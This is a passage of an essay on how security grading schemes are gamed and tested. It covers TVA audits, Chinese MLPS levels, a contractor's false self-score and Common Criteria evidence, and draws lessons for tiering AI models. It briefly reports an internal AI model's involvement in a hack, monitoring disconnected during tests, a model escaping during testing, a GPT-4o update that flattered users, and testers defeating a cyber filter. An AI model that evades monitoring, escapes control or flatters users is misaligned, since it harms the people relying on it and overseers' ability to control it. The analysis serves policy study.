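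The auditors also checked 37 grading documents to see whether TVA had reviewed each system's level within three years, as NIST advises. TVA could show that it had for 32 of them. Of the other five, staff had reviewed one without recording the date. They said the system in another was no longer in use, but they had no documents to prove it. They had postponed the remaining three because those systems were already graded low, and they wanted to deal first with high and moderate systems and those that had never been graded.

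This is a reasonable use of scarce time, but it leaves under-graded systems until last. A system wrongly graded low looks the same on paper as one that belongs there. Checking a few low-graded systems at random would take little time. If an agency has 200 of them and 20 deserve a higher level, a random check of 20 has almost a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

TVA also kept poor records of its reasons. Staff told the auditors that they considered factors such as how much data a system held and what it connected to, but the signed forms mostly listed types of information and their ratings. Of ten systems related to critical infrastructure, only four had properly documented connections, and two had connections to systems that TVA hadn't graded. Records like these would also make a dishonest operator hard to catch, because an auditor can't tell whether the operator weighed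 a factor and rejected it or ignored it to keep the level down.

Chinese police can order a new grading, so officials clearly expected some operators to grade their systems too low. But we can't tell from this rule how often that happens, or how often it is deliberate.

### Splitting one system into several

An operator can also lower a system's level by changing what counts as one system. Suppose a Chinese broker's trading platform has 1.2 million active users a day, which puts it in class four of the securities table. If the broker registers it as two regional platforms with 600,000 users each, both fall into class three, although they share the same staff, software and passwords.

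Splitting a system can lower its level wherever the level depends on how far the harm spreads. The Guangdong hospital with two million patients' records was graded Level 3, but the operator of 20 separate systems with 100,000 records each could argue that each system deserves no more than Level 2, because a leak from one would mainly harm that system's own patients. Splitting would not lower the federal hospital's level, because an altered prescription in any of the 20 systems could still kill a patient.

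Operators also have honest reasons to split systems, but parts that share a login server or administrators' accounts can't really fail separately, so they should share a single level.

In China, assessors sometimes help to draw the boundary of a system they later assess. According to Northern Laboratory's reply to the Beijing Stock Exchange, its competitor 竞远安全 had used outside firms to help clients confirm their system boundaries, grade their systems and write their filing documents. An assessor has less reason to question a boundary that its own contractor helped to draw, though this isn't evidence that anybody split a system to avoid a higher level.

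### A C2 rating without a network

Sometimes the rating is accurate but the buyer misunderstands what it covers. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, recalled that Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business, had earned the Orange Book's C2 rating. The rating applied only to a configuration with no network connection and no removable media.

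Nobody had to lie to produce this result. An office that connected its computers to a network was running a setup the evaluators hadn't rated, and a purchasing officer who only had to check for "C2" might never notice. Schneier claimed he could design an insecure product to meet any general security standard. He also saw a problem with more specific standards, since a guide to the safest settings for one version of an operating system might be obsolete within weeks.

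A rating should therefore list its conditions wherever it appears, and an operator who breaks one should lose the right to rely on the rating. Under this rule, very few offices running Windows NT could have relied on its C2 rating.

### A score of 104 that should have been −142

The clearest case of a false score comes from American defence contracting. Many contractors that handle sensitive data must meet 110 security requirements, and the Defense Department has let them score themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203.

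*Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reports that MORSECORP, which worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. A company with that score is 252 points below the maximum of 110, so it must have failed at least 51 of the 110 requirements, even if every one was worth five points.

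MORSE left its score of 104 in the department's records until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. It also admitted using an outside email provider without making sure the provider met the equivalent of FedRAMP's moderate baseline. Until January 2021, the month it reported its score, it had no consolidated written plans setting out the boundaries of its systems. Without such a plan, a company can easily leave things out when it scores itself.

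MORSE accepted responsibility for these facts, which makes this a much stronger case than TVA's. The facts don't prove that anyone knew the score was wrong in January 2021, since a careless self-assessment could produce the same number. But carelessness is a poor explanation for leaving the score unchanged for 11 months after the consultant's report. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider had given it a lower one.

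The consultant reported its honest findings only to MORSE, so the assessment changed nothing that the Defense Department could see. If assessors had to send their results to the department and the client at the same time, a company couldn't withhold a bad result.

### Checking the self-scores

The department already knew that self-assessment was unreliable. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, traces the change in its rules to the inspector general's 2019 audit of nine contractors. Afterwards the department attached a degree of confidence to each assessment. Confidence is low if the supplier assessed itself, medium if officials have also read its security plans and interviewed it, and high if they have checked its safeguards on site. The official who awards the contract can therefore see when nobody has verified a score, although the label doesn't correct a false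 one.

The department then planned the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that would require outside certification before it awarded contracts. After suppliers and agencies complained about the burden, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker reports that the department estimates the yearly cost to a company at about $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification, not counting the safeguards themselves. The requirements began to enter new contracts in November 2025, at first mainly as self-assessments, with outside certification due to become more common a year later.

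Narrowing the audits to suppliers with more sensitive information makes sense only if officials sort the suppliers correctly. A contractor that persuades the department it holds nothing sensitive avoids the outside audit, just as the operator of a Chinese Level 1 system avoids police oversight.

### Penalties for assessors

An assessor can also produce a false result by being careless or letting unqualified people do the work. The Chinese rule against subcontracting assessments, which Northern Laboratory quotes, also covers firms that disrupt the market with malicious competition. The authorities announce any suspension publicly. Northern Laboratory does much of its work in the second half of the year, so an autumn suspension could be expensive.

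But the line between forbidden subcontracting and permitted "auxiliary work" is so vague that violations are hard to prove. A regulator could test assessors more directly by sending a second team to re-examine a few systems they had passed. If a firm repeatedly missed serious faults, the regulator would have evidence of that regardless of how auxiliary work is defined.

### When the developer writes the tiers

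An AI developer with its own framework can rewrite the standard that applies to it, which neither TVA nor MORSE could do. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Its April 2025 framework allows it to release models with High capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. Under the earlier framework, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards, while under the newer one it grades what the model can do and judges the safeguards separately, so the change was smaller than it appears.

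Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more cautious. The company may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

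The same revision removed several kinds of danger from the list that OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). It thought it didn't yet understand the two kinds of autonomy well enough to put them on the main list. A capability must be measurable to stay on that list, so a danger that is hard to measure gets no threshold of its own, however serious it might be.

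### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it graded High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI chose the higher grade despite that uncertainty, and the dispute was about what the High tier required.

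SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. Under the framework's table of requirements, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

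OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The text gives this reading some support, because the neighbouring column, on risks, describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

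The watchdog's reading seems more natural. The column that lists the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy among the claims a developer might make in a report on its safeguards, so making that claim doesn't excuse the developer from writing the report. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use wouldn't have been adequate for such a report.

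The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But US government testers found it was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI itself thought its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

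OpenAI applied two standards of proof in the same document. It put the model in the higher tier for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the capability. For autonomy, it kept the model out of the higher tier because the model had not demonstrated the capability, although the tests were weaker. If it had used the first standard for both, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

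The allegation remains unproven. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match Californian and European law. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A separate document may make OpenAI's legal promises easier to check, but it may also leave its stricter promises without legal force.

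### Which tests count, and on which version

The way a developer combines its tests can also keep a model in a lower tier. OpenAI uses three cybersecurity tests, and a model must do well on all of them before the company considers it High. The lowest result therefore decides, which is the reverse of the high-water mark. If a model dangerous enough for the High tier has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will fail at least one 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³) and stay in the lower tier.

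OpenAI bases this rule on its study of past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, which concluded that each attack had needed all three of the skills it tests. Even so, small differences in scores can affect a model's grade. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because OpenAI judged it too inconsistent. It scored 87 per cent on the company's benchmark for consistency and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent, a gap of about one of the benchmark's 34 challenges. The difference was much larger in simulated attacks on whole networks, where the newer model completed 80 per cent of the scenarios and the older one 53 per cent, so the higher grade didn't depend on one lucky result.

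Refusals can lower a capability score as well. In one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or sidestepped 30 per cent of the questions, which made it look less capable than it was. An attacker who gets past the refusals can use the model's full ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, a simple correction that other developers could copy.

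A developer must also decide which version of a model to test. Two outside testers, Irregular and Apollo Research, received a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI judged what was representative. Irregular tested the model with web search and without the sandbox that normally confines it, which gave it more freedom than most customers would. Windows NT, by contrast, was rated without its riskiest connections. Allowing the extra freedom is right when the grade measures danger.

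The tests of one important safeguard were less current. OpenAI hired testers to attack the filter that blocks harmful cybersecurity requests, but they used earlier models, and the company changed the filter's settings during the tests. The testers found six methods that defeated the filter on every sample request. OpenAI said that using the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly", and that it would fix the gaps. Testing early is legitimate because it leaves time for repairs, but a developer should repeat at least part of the test on the version it releases, since the repairs and the newer model may interact in ways the earlier tests didn't cover.

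### The model that hacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 critics accused OpenAI of something closer to under-grading. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that an internal model involved in the Hugging Face hack appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote on 4 August that the company may have broken state and federal law, citing reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests.

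One break-in may not be enough to determine a model's grade. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The break-in is strong evidence of autonomy, but a company's servers may be easier to enter than the systems the definition covers.

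OpenAI soon graded another model, Astra, more severely. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in the forthcoming model. *Path to Astra* confirmed the grade on 1 September and called Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, so the company had not graded the Hugging Face model as Critical. Between the two announcements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It had said in 2025 that it would update the framework before that happened. A company that revises a tier's rules when a model is about to enter that tier has a strong incentive to fit the rules to the model.

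OpenAI has also asked for tighter rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training, because the July hack triggered no duty to disclose. Large developers must already submit summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but a model that escapes during a test can do damage before the next summary is due.

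### What has caught or prevented false grades

The TVA auditors found 140 ungraded items by checking the company's own list of equipment and software, which recorded what staff had not yet evaluated. An auditor who had read only the 37 completed grading documents would have missed all of them. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's records of large training runs with the models it has assessed.

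MORSE's own head of security exposed the score, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf when a contractor makes false claims for payment. He received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

That reward matters because outsiders rarely see a company's real safeguards. Suppose a contractor would have to spend $500,000 to meet the requirements and would pay $4.6 million if the government caught it lying. Lying is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below about 11 per cent. An inspector who visits a few contractors a year may not raise the chance that far, but an employee who knows about the lie and has a reason to report it can.

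The law is a limited model for AI because it applies only where the government is paying and usually takes effect after years of false reporting. OpenAI's framework lets employees raise concerns about violations inside the company, and California's law protects some people who report dangers to the authorities, but neither offers a share of a penalty. An employee who expects to lose a very well-paid job may need more than protection from retaliation to come forward.

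OpenAI's decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra suggest that a cautious standard of proof can also work. The company put both models in higher tiers although it couldn't prove that they belonged there and had a commercial interest in lighter duties. It had chosen the warning scores for GPT-5.3-Codex in advance, so a pass was hard to explain away. Astra is weaker evidence, because the first announcement came three days after the attorneys general's letter, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. The standard also didn't settle the question of autonomy, for which OpenAI had no agreed test and could choose how much proof to require.

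## Whether graded schemes have improved security

An accurate grade is worth having only if the safeguards attached to it prevent harm. Graded schemes are more than 40 years old, but there is little evidence on whether their safeguards do this. Researchers have compared product certificates with lists of known flaws, and inspectors rate US federal agencies every year, but there seems to be no study showing that moving a system up a level makes a break-in less likely.

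### Why breach counts mislead

Comparing the number of breaches at each level is a misleading test of whether graded schemes have improved security, because operators put their most valuable systems at the highest levels, and those systems attract more and better attackers. Suppose a moderate system faces five serious attacks a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. A high system faces 50, each with a 0.5 per cent chance because its safeguards are stronger. On average the moderate system suffers 0.1 breaches a year and the high system 0.25. The high system has more breaches even though its safeguards stop three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded against the moderate system's safeguards.

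Many breaches go unrecorded because the victim never notices or prefers to keep quiet, so better monitoring can make a system's record look worse. ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023* counts 32,211 incidents reported by federal agencies in fiscal year 2023, up 9.9 per cent, most of them minor. The White House budget office (OMB)'s report to Congress, *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), relies mainly on the agencies' own data. The agencies were also adopting more defences that year, so the rise could mean more attacks, better detection or both.

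A fair test would compare similar systems at different levels. An authority could assign half of the borderline systems to the stricter level at random, or it could compare systems just above and just below a cut-off. A Chinese broker with 1.05 million daily active users is much like one with 950,000, but only the first falls into class four of the securities table. The comparison would be unreliable if brokers split their platforms to stay below the cut-off, although an unusual number of brokers just below it would be evidence of gaming. Public data like this is so scarce that RAND couldn't say which American compliance regime protects best.

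### Evaluated products under attack

In the late 1990s a new industry of researchers began to expose flaws in commercial software. Lipner writes that their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". By 2005 some of the national authorities behind the Common Criteria were questioning the process. They eventually concluded that detailed product examinations, which required vendors to write extensive design documentation, brought no benefit, and replaced these examinations with narrow lists of security features and a test for each one. In 2014 the American authority stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the core of the Orange Book scheme, didn't improve security enough to justify its cost.

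Officials seldom say this about their own programme, so the statement deserves weight. But it is about value for money, and an evaluation can improve security somewhat and still cost too much. Lipner supports his remark about attacks with a 2008 conference talk, not a count of break-ins. He also came from Microsoft, whose products went through evaluation. Researchers probably looked hardest at the most widely used products, many of which were evaluated, and this extra scrutiny could hide a modest benefit from evaluation.

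### Matching certificates to known flaws

*sec-certs* (2023), by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, provides better data. It describes software that collects every Common Criteria certificate, 5,356 at the time, and looks for the certified products in the US National Vulnerability Database, which scores most known flaws by severity. The software found matching product records for only 684 certificates. It linked 362 certified products to a total of 3,114 flaws. About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after the product was certified. Vendors may have fixed some of the earlier ones in the certified version.

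The Common Criteria have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), and evaluators examine a product more closely at each higher level. If the extra scrutiny works, products with higher EALs should have fewer or milder flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. A value of −1 would mean products with higher assurance always had fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no such tendency. They also tested individual requirements that contribute to the EAL.

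| Requirement | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with higher EALs had about as many known flaws as other products, but the flaws were less severe. This is the best evidence that scrutiny helps, because one severe flaw can do more damage than several minor ones. It doesn't prove that the evaluation was the cause, since vendors that seek a high EAL may already be more careful, or their products may be simpler.

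The study also left out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The software found only two distinct flaws for the whole category. Leaving them out removes much of the top of the scale. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues calculate in *Chain of trust* (2024) that smartcards hold 72 per cent of the active certificates at EAL4 or above.

A certificate can also stay in force while known flaws remain in the product. Vendors can make small changes through "maintenance updates" without a full re-evaluation. The researchers read 25 of these updates for products with known flaws. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the part of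 the product that evaluators had examined, but they gave their reasoning in a document that the public can't read.

### Flaws in highly certified chips

In 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in the software that certain Infineon chips used to create encryption keys. The flaw let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public one. The chips had certificates at high assurance levels, and governments used them in identity cards. An Austrian health-services provider warned EU governments in June, but its warning named two products built on a different chip with the same faulty software. Estonia did not learn until early September that its cards were affected. Estonians could use the cards to vote online, and municipal elections were shortly to follow.

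In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software. An attacker who got hold of a vulnerable device, such as a YubiKey 5 login key, could recover its secret key by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gave off. Evaluators had missed the flaw for 14 years, through about 80 high-level evaluations.

These cases show that expert evaluators can repeatedly miss serious flaws. We can't tell from them whether uncertified chips are worse, because researchers have more reason to attack the certified chips used in passports and bank cards.

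Certification also affects how far such a flaw spreads. A card maker that builds on a certified chip only has to show evaluators that it used the chip correctly, so many vendors choose the same few chips. Janovsky and colleagues found that about a dozen chips underlie more than 10 per cent of all certified products. The most widely used one, on which 77 other products depended, contained the ROCA software. Chips with higher assurance levels also tended to have more products built on them. This reuse saves money and is usually sensible, but a flaw in a highly rated chip can then affect dozens of products at once.

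German and Dutch authorities try to limit this risk by requiring the oldest component to be re-evaluated every 18 months. About 1 per cent of Dutch smartcard certificates relied on a component certificate more than 18 months old, compared with 23 per cent of German ones. Some re-evaluations may have gone unpublished, but the gap suggests that the two authorities enforce the same rule very differently.

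### How inspectors rate federal agencies

The evidence on whole systems comes mainly from inspectors general. Until 2015 they mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had trained its staff in security. They now use a five-step maturity scale, which is separate from the low, moderate and high levels of FIPS 199. The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), OMB guidance on the website of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, defines the steps.

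| Maturity level | State of the agency's security programme |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events |
| 2. Defined | Written policies, which staff don't apply consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff apply the policies, but the agency lacks good measures of how well they work |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well the policies work and makes changes |
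| 5. Optimized | The policies are routine, and the agency updates them as threats and its needs change |

OMB regards Level 4 as effective. For fiscal 2025, inspectors scored 20 core and five supplemental metrics and averaged the scores in each area. They could call a programme below Level 4 effective if its level suited the agency's risks.

The results for that year varied widely. EPA OIG (2026) put the Environmental Protection Agency at Level 4 overall and on 19 of the 25 metrics. HUD OIG put the housing department at Level 3, with an average of 3.13 on the core metrics. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the required standard in nine of ten areas but reached Level 5 in incident response.

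Inspectors can also reach opposite verdicts from similar scores. The health department was at Level 3 on the core metrics and Level 1 on the supplemental ones, and HHS OIG reported a rating of "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row. The AbilityOne Commission, a small agency that arranges federal purchases from employers of blind and disabled people, was also at Level 3, but AbilityOne OIG's *Final Report* records its programme as effective. The difference may be reasonable, because a higher rating may cost a small agency with simple systems more than it is worth, as the inspectors' joint council, CIGIE, explains in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). But because inspectors have this discretion, "effective" is a poor measure for comparing agencies.

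The averages can mislead too. An agency that scored 5 on 16 core metrics and 1 on the other four would average 4.2, even if one of the four was its control over who can log in. The average has no equivalent of the Chinese rule that a system with a major hazard can't pass.

Large agencies have made little progress on this scale. GAO found that the share of the 23 largest civilian agencies with effective programmes stayed between 22 and 30 per cent from 2017 to 2020. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports that 18 of the 23 were ineffective in 2021 and 15 in 2022. CIGIE reports a much higher share of effective programmes, about 60 per cent from 2020 to 2023, because it counts more than 80 agencies, most of them small. According to MeriTalk, the small agencies' rate was about 45 per cent higher than the large agencies' rate.

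These ratings don't measure whether grading works. Inspectors rate the whole agency, so the results don't show whether systems graded high are safer than those graded moderate. The scale also rewards an agency for measuring its security, which doesn't necessarily mean it has fewer break-ins. OMB tells inspectors to consider incidents and penetration tests as well, but lets them decide how much weight to give these. Agencies and inspectors told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful, and GAO recommended that OMB improve them.

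The low ratings suggest that some agencies have written policies without applying them, which could explain poor results even if the safeguards in a control baseline work well. A study of outcomes would therefore need to record which safeguards each system had in place, as well as its level.

The inspectors' capacity is also shrinking. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that the inspectors' half-yearly reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average, though a 43-day government shutdown probably contributed to the delay.

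### The missing Chinese study

There appears to be no public study of whether MLPS has reduced breaches. A news report of a large Chinese breach isn't useful evidence unless it states the level at which the system was filed, and even then one case can't establish a breach rate.

China could produce the best evidence on this question. Operators file every system at Level 2 or above with the police, who also investigate computer crime, so the Ministry of Public Security could match incidents to filings and check whether systems that passed their last assessment suffered fewer breaches than those that failed. It could also compare Level 2 systems with the least critical Level 3 systems in the same industry. The 2025 refiling should have made the levels more accurate, which would make such a study easier.

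### Benefits that are easier to show

The strongest argument for graded schemes is that they raise the minimum level of security. Lipner, who thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, still writes that it undoubtedly made vendors more aware of security. It may also have helped to spread the basic access controls of C2, though nobody knows how much it helped.

Graded schemes also produce records that wouldn't otherwise exist. An operator has to list its systems before it can grade them, and auditors can then look for gaps in the list. GAO noted that more agencies reported meeting their goals for managing the security of their software for fiscal 2020, although overall ratings had hardly changed.

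Certificates have been useful in the same way, even where the evaluators had missed the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues traced ROCA through references between certificates, linking 16 certificates to the flaw directly and finding another 119 that referred to those. The researchers who discovered TPM-Fail, a flaw in computer security chips, had named one affected certificate, and the software helped find six. Such a tool could have helped Estonia in the summer of 2017, although an expert would still have needed to notice that its chip shared software with the ones in the Austrian warning.

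Direct measurements of lower risk are rare. The State Department's scanning programme is the clearest example, but its score counted known weaknesses rather than attacks. The improvement also came from frequent checks, so the programme provides little evidence about the value of grading.

Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, take a more favourable view of cybersecurity rules and argue that guardrails can speed up innovation. If they are right, the rules are less of a burden than critics fear, but that wouldn't show that the rules prevent breaches.

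### Baker's verdict

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, reviewed this history for a Microsoft series on AI testing in 2025. He recalls in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that many experts were sure the answer to insecure computers was to set standards and enforce them with tests. He thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer sixty years after time-sharing created the problem, but "at best a partial success". He attributes its failures partly to politics and policy, and expects AI standards to succeed and fail in similar ways.

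The evidence supports "partial success" for basic features and record-keeping. Graded schemes have done worse at the harder task of finding deep flaws, although higher EALs are linked to milder flaws, which is a reason not to dismiss close scrutiny. Baker's emphasis on politics also fits cases where the test itself was adequate. For example, FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration had defined its policies but not applied them consistently, which better testing wouldn't have changed.

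### What AI regulators should record

Judging by this record, AI tiers will probably lead developers to keep better records and adopt the safeguards that assessors check for. They will be less reliable at catching flaws that no tester thought to look for. A model could pass every assessment in the top tier and still have such a flaw, and every product built on it could inherit the flaw. Reported incidents will probably rise in the first years as developers start looking for them, and critics may wrongly take this as proof that the rules have failed.

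Regulators can't wait for data on serious incidents to show whether stricter tiers improve security. Suppose the chance that somebody steals a developer's model weights is 10 per cent a year under ordinary safeguards and 5 per cent under the stricter tier. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 developer-years of data for each group. With ten developers in each group, collecting that data would take 43 years.

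They need measures that produce results sooner. The most useful would be the time and money that hired attackers need to defeat a safeguard, measured the same way every year. If stricter safeguards make a break-in take several times as long, a few dozen tests could show it. A regulator should also collect four kinds of records.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses, with the model version and its tier at the time | Comparing tiers, which federal ratings can't do for FIPS 199 levels |
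| Numbers of users, requests and detected attacks | Turning counts into rates, so that a popular model doesn't look dangerous only because more people use it |
| Results of every assessment, with the assessor's name | Checking whether a pass predicts fewer incidents, and which assessors miss the most |
| Products and internal tools that depend on each model | Finding everyone affected when a flaw appears |

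PostQuantum, a trade site, argues that in the institutions that grew up around computer security, independent evaluation is necessary but isn't enough without both evidence from incidents and a duty to disclose them.

A regulator should start collecting data at least a year before the stricter duties apply, so that it has an earlier period to compare with. It should also require a shorter report from developers below the threshold. If only developers in the top tier have to report, they will look worse than everyone else and there will be no control group.

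Lawmakers should also be slow to reward compliance before such data exist. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that gives businesses legal protection after a data breach if they had adopted suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Lawfare podcast *Bryan Choi on NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Rozenshtein, Choi and Patja, 2024) discusses Choi's argument that the widespread faith in NIST as a setter of security standards is misplaced. Similar legal protection for AI developers would encourage them to join a scheme, but by weakening their liability for harm, it would also weaken a reason to do more than the scheme requires. A legislature could make the protection temporary and renew it only if the developers who complied had fewer or less serious incidents.

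## Where AI models differ from information systems

Graded schemes rely on every system having an operator who can repair it, restrict it or turn it off. When an authority re-grades a system or orders a repair, that operator has to act. An AI model may have no such operator, because it is a file that people can copy. A regulator can't solve that problem by defining better levels or choosing better assessors.

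### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. People download it more than three million times a month from one site. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a better version but couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

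Re-grading a published model changes very little. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines on general-purpose models that it has the power to recall a model from the market. A recall could end a hosted service or close the official download page, but anyone who had already downloaded or stolen a copy would still have it.

Authorities may not know where copies of a model are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen compare these models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Another House committee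 warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later was slow and expensive. The chairmen object to the models' Chinese origin, but a model from any country would be as hard to remove. It would probably be harder to remove than a router, because an inspector can physically locate a router.

Open models are also close to the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026.

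These lags suggest how long rules for closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation. OpenAI graded its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If the lag stays at six or seven months, and an open developer publishes what it builds, anyone could download a model of similar ability by about April 2027. This projection is rough because AISI saw unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps.

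Security officials have dealt with irreversible losses before. Nobody can take back a leaked war plan, or the 21.5 million background investigation records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management. The military responded by controlling access before a leak could happen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that every step before releasing open weights matters more because the release is irreversible.

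A copied model can keep doing new work, whereas a stolen document only informs its reader. Developers also publish weights on purpose, often for good reasons. Publishing them lets outside researchers examine the model and lets a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) proposes stricter grading before a model's weights are published. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. It calls for lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and for tests of what a skilled attacker could get from the weights after removing the safeguards.

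They don't say how much lower, but a simple formula gives an idea:

expected harm = chance of missing a danger × harm per month × months of exposure

Suppose a developer would notice the danger in a hosted model and withdraw it within a month, while a published model would stay useful to attackers for two years. The expected harm is equal only if the chance of missing the danger is 24 times smaller for the published model. A regulator that would accept a 2.4 per cent chance for the hosted model should therefore accept only 0.1 per cent for the published one.

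Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as published weights. It could have stopped at any point before the last stage. Tse and colleagues would also consider how much a release adds to what people can already get. That test is reasonable for a single model, but they acknowledge that many small additions can amount to a large one.

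### Skills copied through a model's answers

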